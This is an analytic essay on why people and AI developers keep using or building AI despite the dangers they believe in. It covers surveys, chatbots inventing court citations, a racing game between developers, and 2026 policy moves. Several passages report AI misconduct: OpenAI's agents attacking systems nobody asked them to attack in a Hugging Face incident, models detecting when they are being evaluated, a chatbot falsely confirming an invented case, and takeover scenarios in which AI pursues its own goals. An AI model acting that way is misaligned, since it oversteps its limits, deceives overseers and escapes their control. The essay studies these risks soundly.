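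Gallup found a stronger link in a study for Microsoft, with about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries. People who use AI often generally trust it more and worry less. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), the Gallup scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell says nobody knows which causes which. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. To find out, researchers could follow employees whose companies start requiring AI, since those employees didn't choose to use it. If their worry fell compared with that of employees elsewhere, using AI would be part of the reason.

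In the United States, people who use AI worry about it more than the global pattern suggests. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 74% of all American adults are worried, as are 68% of daily users. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of people over 50). If using AI calms people, something else must be raising worry among the young by more than use lowers it.

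### Worrying about AI and finding it useful

A person who worries about AI but uses it every day may still be consistent. One of the main worries is job loss. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. A bookkeeper who expects this can't save her profession by avoiding AI herself, and she may put herself at more risk if her colleagues use it. Half of employees fear being left behind if they don't use AI, according to IDM's *Most people use AI regularly at work, but global survey finds concerns*.

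Many worries are also about what other people will do, so they need not stop the people who have them from using AI. The most common worries in Verian's survey were that people would use AI irresponsibly (75%) and that it would spread misinformation (74%). People also see less danger to themselves than to society. In Pew's February survey, 40% of Americans expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them. Meanwhile, 30% of all adults, or about three in five chatbot users, said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it.

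There is some evidence that benefits matter more to people than risks when they decide what to think of AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), based on a survey in 47 countries, includes a statistical model of how far people accept AI's use in society. The model gives each link a number, with larger numbers for stronger links. Expecting benefits has a direct link to acceptance of 0.22. It also has a link of 0.23 to trust, which in turn has a link of 0.43 to acceptance. Seeing risks has much weaker links, of −0.05 to acceptance and −0.08 to trust. Multiplying along the indirect route and adding the direct one gives the total for each:

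benefits: 0.22 + (0.23 × 0.43) ≈ 0.32

risks: −0.05 + (−0.08 × 0.43) ≈ −0.08

The benefits people expect from AI predict their acceptance of it about four times as strongly as the risks they see. The report gives this as part of the reason people use AI despite their concerns. That would be a good explanation if people had weighed the benefits against the risks, but the model can't show that they did. As the affect heuristic predicts, liking AI may lead someone both to approve of it and to expect benefits from it.

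To find people who believe in a danger but fail to act on it, we should ask about dangers that users could reduce through their own choices, rather than about general worry over AI.

### People who hold back

Some people act on their worries about AI by avoiding chatbots. Just over half of US adults never use them, and *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports their reasons. Of these non-users, 54% said a major reason was concern about how their personal information would be used, and 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. About 28% of all US adults therefore avoid chatbots at least partly to protect their privacy.

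Caution is easy for people who don't want to use chatbots, and 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, making it the most common one. Only 3% gave fear of being judged as a major reason. Half the country doesn't use chatbots, so a low figure is what one would expect if embarrassment mostly discourages people from standing out.

People who use AI but limit it are better evidence than non-users that worry can change behaviour, because they have some idea of what they are giving up. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), a survey of 2,055 UK adults in June, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used. The most common reasons were concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for their current way of working (22%). The youngest adults were more likely than older ones both to use AI regularly and to limit their use.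 The survey didn't record how people limited it, so they might, for example, have kept clients' names out of a chatbot or used it four days a week instead of five.

If people who act on their worries tend to stop using AI, the worried people who still use it will disproportionately be those who don't act. A survey of users alone would then underestimate how much worry changes behavior.

### Known dangers at work

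A lawyer who asks a chatbot for court decisions to support her argument is a much clearer example. She knows that chatbots sometimes invent decisions, the harm would fall on her and her client, and she can prevent it by looking each one up.

Many people skip checks of this kind. KPMG reports that in the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. But the first figure includes anyone who has ever done this, and often there is little to check. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one answer in fifty is wrong and that checking takes three minutes. If a mistake would take half an hour to fix, the average loss from not checking is 30 minutes ÷ 50, or 36 seconds, so it makes sense not to check. If a mistake would lead to 40 hours of apologies, hearings and rewriting for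 a lawyer, she loses an average of 48 minutes for each case she doesn't look up, far more than the three minutes checking takes. Researchers would have to ask what people were using the answers for to distinguish those who had good reason to skip the check from those who didn't.

In the best-known case of a lawyer relying on invented citations, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who had done the research said he hadn't realised that it could invent cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was, but this check couldn't have worked. Lawyers have kept filing invented citations since then, and many of them had presumably heard the story. But knowing that chatbots invent cases is different from believing that there may be one in your own brief, just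 as people can know about radon without having formed a view about their own cellar.

Sharing confidential information with AI tools is a different sort of danger, because most of the harm falls on someone else. The Melbourne researchers reported in Startup Daily, an Australian news site, that 48% of employees had put sensitive company or customer information into public AI tools, and 44% admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. Another survey, reported by the trade site SMBtech, found that 40% of Australian respondents had entered customer data into tools outside their company's systems, while 82% believed that their company had an AI policy. At least 22% must therefore fall into both groups.

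Some of these people may never have read the rules, and a few policies may allow what they do, but they can't all be unaware that they are breaking a rule. They can, however, break a rule without believing that doing so is dangerous. An employee may think that the rule is fussy and that pasting in a spreadsheet will do no harm. To find out whether she is ignoring a danger she believes in, the surveys would need to measure how likely she thinks a leak is and what she thinks it would do to her or her customers.

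Approval habits are even harder to interpret. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in an AI coding agent. Most of those prompts are probably harmless. If only one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99%, so a high overall rate doesn't show whether users read the prompts before approving them.

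### What a warning could add

Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes, but most people already think so. DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, found that 74% of adults were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. In Verian's survey, 60% of those who took legal, financial or personal advice from AI were concerned about its accuracy, almost the same as the 61% of all adults. Those who were concerned took the advice anyway, although they may have checked it.

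A notice under every answer also doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Suppose a lawyer gets 100 answers, of which five are wrong, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking all of them takes five hours, or an hour for each mistake she finds. If a better warning marks 20 answers as doubtful, including four of the five wrong ones, checking those takes an hour, or 15 minutes for each mistake. The better warning makes checking quicker, and it needn't frighten her or make her believe that chatbots are less reliable. In the experiments on health, making precautions easier was also the kind of change that helped most.

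A fair test of a warning has to count both the wrong answers people accept and the right ones they reject. Suppose people accept 90% of all answers without a warning, and that a warning makes them generally warier, so that they accept 70% of both right and wrong answers. Out of 100 answers with five mistakes, they would then accept one fewer mistake on average, but they would also reject 19 more right answers. An experimenter who counted only the accepted mistakes would conclude that the warning worked.

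Researchers should plant known mistakes in a chatbot's answers during a realistic task and randomly assign people to see no warning, a standing notice or warnings on particular answers. The study should run for several weeks, because people who check answers when a notice is new may stop noticing it within days. Researchers should record which answers people accept rather than ask how much they trust the chatbot, since people can say they trust it less and still copy its answers.

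### Whether users will learn from harm

If warnings do little, it is reasonable to hope that people will learn from being harmed instead. Most people learn from experience to be careful with hot pans and online sellers, and chatbots give far more chances to learn than floods do, since a daily user might see several thousand answers in a year. Users could also learn which mistakes matter, whereas a general warning might make them needlessly cautious about everything. Some people already have harm to learn from. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43% of people have experienced or witnessed negative outcomes from AI use.

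But people learn much better from a harm that comes quickly, that they can see, and that happens to them. The harms from AI differ a lot in these respects:

| Harm | When it appears | Whether the user notices | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that won't run | Within minutes | Nearly always | The user |
| An invented court case | Days to months later | Yes, if the judge or the other side looks it up | The lawyer and her client |
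| Bad medical advice | Days to years later | Sometimes, but illness has many causes | The user |
| Confidential data in a public tool | Much later, if ever | Rarely | Mostly customers and the employer |
| A skill lost through disuse | Over years | Only when she has to work without AI | The user |

Programmers should therefore learn quickly that a chatbot's code may not run. They may learn much less about code that runs but gives a slightly wrong answer or leaves a security hole. Someone who pastes her customers' details into a chatbot may do it for years without learning anything, because even if the details leak, nobody is likely to trace the leak back to her.

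Mistakes that nobody notices cause a problem that more experience won't solve. If one answer in twenty is wrong but a user notices only one mistake in five, she will see a mistake in about one answer in a hundred:

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

The user will conclude that the chatbot is 99% accurate when it is 95% accurate. The householder by the river was misled by a small sample of ten or twenty years, but the chatbot user could collect ten thousand answers and would only become more confident in the wrong figure.

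The problem gets worse if she acts on that figure. While she checks everything, she finds nearly all the mistakes and knows that one answer in twenty is wrong. If she gets busy and stops checking, she notices fewer mistakes, which seems to confirm that she was right to stop. She would have to keep checking a few answers at random to learn how often she needs to check. A more accurate chatbot does less harm, but it also gives her fewer reminders that mistakes happen, and she may start trusting it with more important work.

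The surveys contain only indirect evidence about whether users have learned caution. Frequent users in Gallup's study trust AI's accuracy more than other people do. If being harmed had made them cautious, one might expect them to trust it less, but those who were badly hurt may have stopped using AI. Frequent users may also have correctly learned that AI is more accurate than other people think. Pew's polls found no big change in concern between 2024 and 2026, when millions of Americans started using chatbots, but some of these new users may have become warier while others relaxed.

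Young Americans use AI heavily and have become more negative about it. Gallup reports that 47% of those under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. The change may reflect worry about their careers rather than experience with bad answers, since the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% over the same year.

The Melbourne survey comes closer. If its figures for unchecked reliance and for mistakes describe the same employees, at least 22% of them have done both (66 + 56 − 100). The survey doesn't show whether they relied on AI, made a mistake and became careful, or made a mistake and carried on as before. Researchers could find out by following employees for a year and comparing those who make a costly mistake with colleagues in similar work who don't. They should measure how long any extra care lasts, since flood insurance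 purchases rose after a flood and then fell. They should also check whether it extends to other tasks. A lawyer fined for citing an invented case will probably look up every case from then on, but may still trust a chatbot's summary of a contract.

Invented citations should be among the easiest AI harms to learn from, even for lawyers who haven't filed one, because the penalty is public, the cause is obvious, and looking up the case prevents the mistake. Courts still find invented citations, but many more lawyers use chatbots than in 2023, so the number of bad filings could rise even if each user had become more careful. If a hundred times as many lawyers used chatbots and each was a tenth as likely to file an invented case, courts would still receive ten times as many invented cases.

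### Five explanations of an unchecked brief

A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases may still file a brief without looking up the cases a chatbot gave her. Gendler's theory suggests that after twenty years of reading real citations, she automatically trusts anything that looks like one, and an invented citation has the same party names, year and page number. This alief might persist, contrary to what she believes, however many articles she reads about chatbots. If so, she should be more likely to look up a case when the citation is badly formatted than when it is neat, even after someone has told her that neatness has nothing to do with whether the case exists.

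Slovic or Loewenstein might say that the lawyer is not afraid. Poll questions are mostly about AI in general, so the polls don't rule this out, even though many daily users say they are worried. A lawyer can dread what AI will do to her profession and feel no fear about a particular citation. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask how uneasy she feels about that citation just before she files it.

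Hertwig and his colleagues would expect the lawyer to give the danger less weight if she has filed forty briefs without trouble than if she had only read about it. Gallup's finding that frequent users trust AI more fits this explanation, but people who already trust AI may also use it more. Better evidence would be the same lawyer checking less and less as her run of good luck continues, then starting to check again after a single bad case.

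She may also not really believe there is a problem. She may be concerned about accuracy in general but never have applied that concern to her own work. A bet like the householder's could test this. Suppose she had a ticket that paid $100 if her brief contained an invented case. If she would sell it for ten cents, she trusts the brief, even if she says she worries about chatbots.

The view that inaction is reasonable explains the general polls best. It explains why people who fear for society still use chatbots and don't check a recipe. It can also explain the pasted spreadsheet, at least for an employee who cares only about herself, since she saves an hour and her customers bear the risk. It explains the lawyer's behavior less well, because she would lose far more from one invented case than she gains by skipping a three-minute check. Even if judges seldom look cases up, the opposing side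 has a strong reason to.

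## Whether AI companies and governments act on the dangers they describe

Some of the people who build AI think it might kill everyone, including them, so one might expect them to be far more careful than a lawyer who risks a fine for citing an invented case. The self-preservation argument is that the public can rely on AI companies to stop in time, because nobody will knowingly deploy a system that could well kill them.

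The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a version of this argument in 2018 in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He grants that one can imagine a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer", but answers, "Don't build one." He finds it absurd that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. In his view, engineers develop AI like any other technology, in small steps, and test it before they use it. Pinker relies more on engineers' competence than on their fear of death, but that fear would give them a strong reason to be competent.

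The argument works only if the people in charge recognise the danger, would suffer from it themselves, and can remove it by holding back.

### Recognising the danger

Many experts don't think AI is very dangerous, so they aren't failing to act on their beliefs when they build it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to reconstruct both men's reasoning from podcast interviews. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a self-modifying AI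 safe forever would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about what will happen.

Field also surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). The two views are compatible, since someone may find a 2% risk worrying and still think people who say 20% are exaggerating. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, so the percentages are rough.

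Even executives who take the danger seriously and want to live may release a dangerous model because their tests didn't reveal the danger. Pinker assumed that tests would reveal a dangerous system. Anthropic has since warned investors that its models may detect when it is evaluating them, which it calls "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the company added that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release and serious incidents.

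### Who would suffer

An extinction would kill the executives too, but self-preservation could still favour taking the risk. Suppose an executive has a one in four chance of dying of disease in the next fifteen years. Powerful AI would halve that chance, but building it carries a 10% chance of killing everyone. (All three figures are invented.) Without the AI, his chance of being alive in fifteen years is 75%. With it, his chance is slightly better:

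0.9 × 0.875 ≈ 0.79

A twenty-year-old with only a 1% chance of dying of disease would see her chance of survival fall from 99% to about 90%. By building the AI, the executive would protect himself but leave most of the people he put at risk worse off.

Smaller disasters mainly harm other people. In the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI's executives might have feared for their company's reputation but had no reason to fear for their lives.

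### Builders who expect a catastrophe

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade.

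Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his explanation that in a takeover AI systems would pursue their own goals, and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary citizen is to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance of this is "something like a coin flip". A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. (At a steady 10% a year, the risk over three years would be about 27%. But he thinks much of the risk lies beyond the first year, and the coin flip assumes full speed.)

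People who build AI while warning of its dangers have long been accused of not meaning what they say. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the industry leaders who had signed a public warning about extinction believed the danger was close, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. It concluded that most of them probably thought runaway AI was still some way off. That was a fair guess in 2023, but it can't explain why people who expect a serious risk within a year continue their work.

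Amodei gives his reasons for building AI in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He hopes AI will cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers can change the chance of disaster by how they work, so building AI is not like rolling dice. He also thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

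These are respectable reasons, but someone who wanted to keep a very profitable job would also give them. Anthropic's actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. The company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. He had written that pacing didn't mean halting technical progress, so the release didn't break his word, but it can't have slowed anyone down. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That seems very little for a danger of 10% or more, although some safety work may depend more on researchers' time than on computing power.

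On the other hand, Anthropic has, at considerable cost, refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. According to CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), the news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company would presumably have liked to show a new model. These cases fit the self-preservation argument fairly well, because a company can remove the danger from a particular product or use by refusing to sell it, but can't remove the danger from AI in general that way.

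Some people act on the dangers by leaving their jobs. An Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns a few days before Amodei's first essay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). But someone who thinks the work will go on without them may reasonably decide to stay and make it safer.

### A game between two developers

Two developers can both fear a catastrophe and still race each other. Suppose A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both hold back, 10% if one races and 12% if both do. Each counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 points. A developer that races alone gains 200 points, which cover its profits and any good it expects to do, and its rival gains nothing. If both make the same choice, each gains 60 points.

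A developer's expected result is its gain minus the expected loss from a catastrophe. If A races alone, its result is:

200 − (0.10 × 1,000) = 100

The other results follow in the same way:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: −100, B: 100 |
| **A races** | A: 100, B: −100 | A: −60, B: −60 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (100 rather than 50) or races (−60 rather than −100). The same is true for B, so both race and end up with −60, though each would have had 50 if both had held back. Each developer counts a catastrophe as five times as bad as winning the race is good, and includes it in full when deciding what to do. Their decision to race can therefore be explained without assuming that they lack an alief about the danger.

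More dread could still change what they do. Suppose each counted a catastrophe as a loss of 2,000 points. If B held back, A would get 40 points by holding back too and 0 by racing. If B raced, A would get −180 by racing and −200 by holding back. So A would want to do whatever B did, and would hold back if it thought the chance of B holding back was more than one in three. If A counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 3,000 points, it would hold back even if B raced.

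But dread can also push a developer to race. Suppose developer A considers itself unusually careful, and thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 12% if B races alone but 11% if A races too. By its own estimate, A makes the world slightly safer by racing, and the more it fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to build. This is close to Amodei's case for founding Anthropic. Several companies can each believe they are the most careful, though at most one of them can be right.

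The risk of theft makes holding back even harder. Christiano told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed using it for safety reasons, there was a good chance it would be stolen or leaked. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano expects this to take at least months.

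### Whether missing alarm plays a part

The game shows why frightened developers might race, but it doesn't show that real developers are frightened, or that they are as trapped as A and B. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he admits that few people share his view. If he is right about both, rivalry is only part of the problem, and another part is that so few people at those companies want to pause. Many of them may think the risk is lower than he does, or that the benefits are worth it.

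Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspects that the inaction is less deliberate. In a 2022 survey, 48% of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-term effects would be extremely bad, but Bensinger saw little sign of such concern in how people in the field talked. Most researchers didn't seem to have worked out why things would go well. He thinks they had an implicit sense that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence of danger. He also thinks people discuss human extinction in the detached way they discuss myths and novels, though they would be horrified to hear that their own child was ill.

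In Gendler's terms, the implicit sense that Bensinger describes would be a contrary alief. A researcher who has helped to release a dozen models without disaster might feel that the next release will go the same way. However, a researcher who ticks "10%" on a survey may never have thought about the figure before and may never use it again. If so, the answer doesn't reflect a belief, and the researcher's failure to act on it needs no explanation.

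Others in the debate describe a lack of feeling more directly. Wells, a Canadian journalist, had been "distractedly reading" about the dangers of AI for some time, but they felt more real and urgent after the Toronto lectures. Carlsmith, too, found that using better models shook him more than the arguments had. Amodei says two things convinced him of the need to slow down: AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident. He warns that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, and says every leading AI company should act as if it had happened to them. He seems to think that reading about somebody else's accident isn't enough. But he also learned something from the incident about how groups of agents behave, so his change of mind isn't clear evidence that he had lacked feeling before.

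One way to separate these explanations would be to ask researchers at each company privately whether they would agree to a pause if an independent body could confirm that every rival had paused too. In the game, A and B would both agree, because 50 is better than −60. Fear of losing to a rival can't explain why researchers who put the risk at 20% would refuse. Some will say that the benefits of AI are worth a 20% risk, or that a pause would achieve nothing. Any who can't give a reason but still see no need to agree are the people Bensinger has in mind.

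Leaders of some of the largest AI companies joined Amodei's call for a slowdown within two days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). These calls fit the idea that rivalry keeps companies from slowing down, since companies in that position should ask for an agreement. But an executive risks very little by supporting a slowdown that he doesn't expect to happen.

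### What governments did in 2026

The US government had begun to act, hesitantly, before the calls for a slowdown. In June, Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies made voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

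The government and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the end of the year each company must form a team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House has also considered making the framework binding.

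Amodei says the White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help one country warn the other about an accident, but it doesn't commit either to slowing down. Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on safety as well, though he acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify.

By early December, many statements and a few actions had followed the summer's incident. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as its employees. OpenAI had cancelled a model after its own tests. The deadlines for the accord's promises had not yet arrived. It is hard to say how much of this the incident caused, since AI was also improving faster and employees were speaking out. If companies respond to incidents as households respond to floods, their efforts will peak within a year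 or so and then decline, so the number of embedded evaluators after two years without an incident would be more informative than the number now.

### Rules that work without fear

Homeowners with government-backed mortgages in high-risk flood zones buy flood insurance because they have to, even if they don't fear the river or believe the flood map. Rules for AI companies could work the same way, by changing the companies' incentives.

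In the original game, racing beats holding back by 50 points if the rival holds back and by 40 if the rival races. A fine of 60 points on every developer that races would therefore make holding back the better choice in both cases, without changing how much the developers fear a catastrophe. If auditors caught only half of the developers that raced, the fine would have to be more than 100 points, because the average penalty for racing would be only half the fine.

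Audits without fines, like those in the accord, would change nothing in that game. They could help if each developer counted a catastrophe as a loss of 2,000 points, because each would then be willing to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and an audit could give it reason to trust. Amodei gives this as a reason for embedded evaluators, whom he calls the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has more reason to be lenient.

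Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. A manager who feels nothing about a leaked health database may still feel strongly about the bill for it, and an insurer that charged careless companies more would make them pay before anything went wrong. But a company can't lose more than it has. If one worth $500 billion did $2 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a quarter of it, so even the threat of bankruptcy would leave it too careless. Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Liability therefore suits smaller disasters, while the largest ones need rules that apply before any harm happens.

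Amodei proposes several rules of this kind, which would legally require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and obey speed limits that stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would also bind a developer's rivals in the same country, so the developer wouldn't fall behind them by obeying it.

Politicians may still need to feel some alarm before they pass a law, and they have the same reasons as everyone else to put it off. But they need to feel alarmed only once, because a law stays in force after the alarm fades, whereas a household has to decide every year whether to renew its flood insurance. The accord is more like the insurance, since the companies can stop complying without penalty whenever they lose interest.
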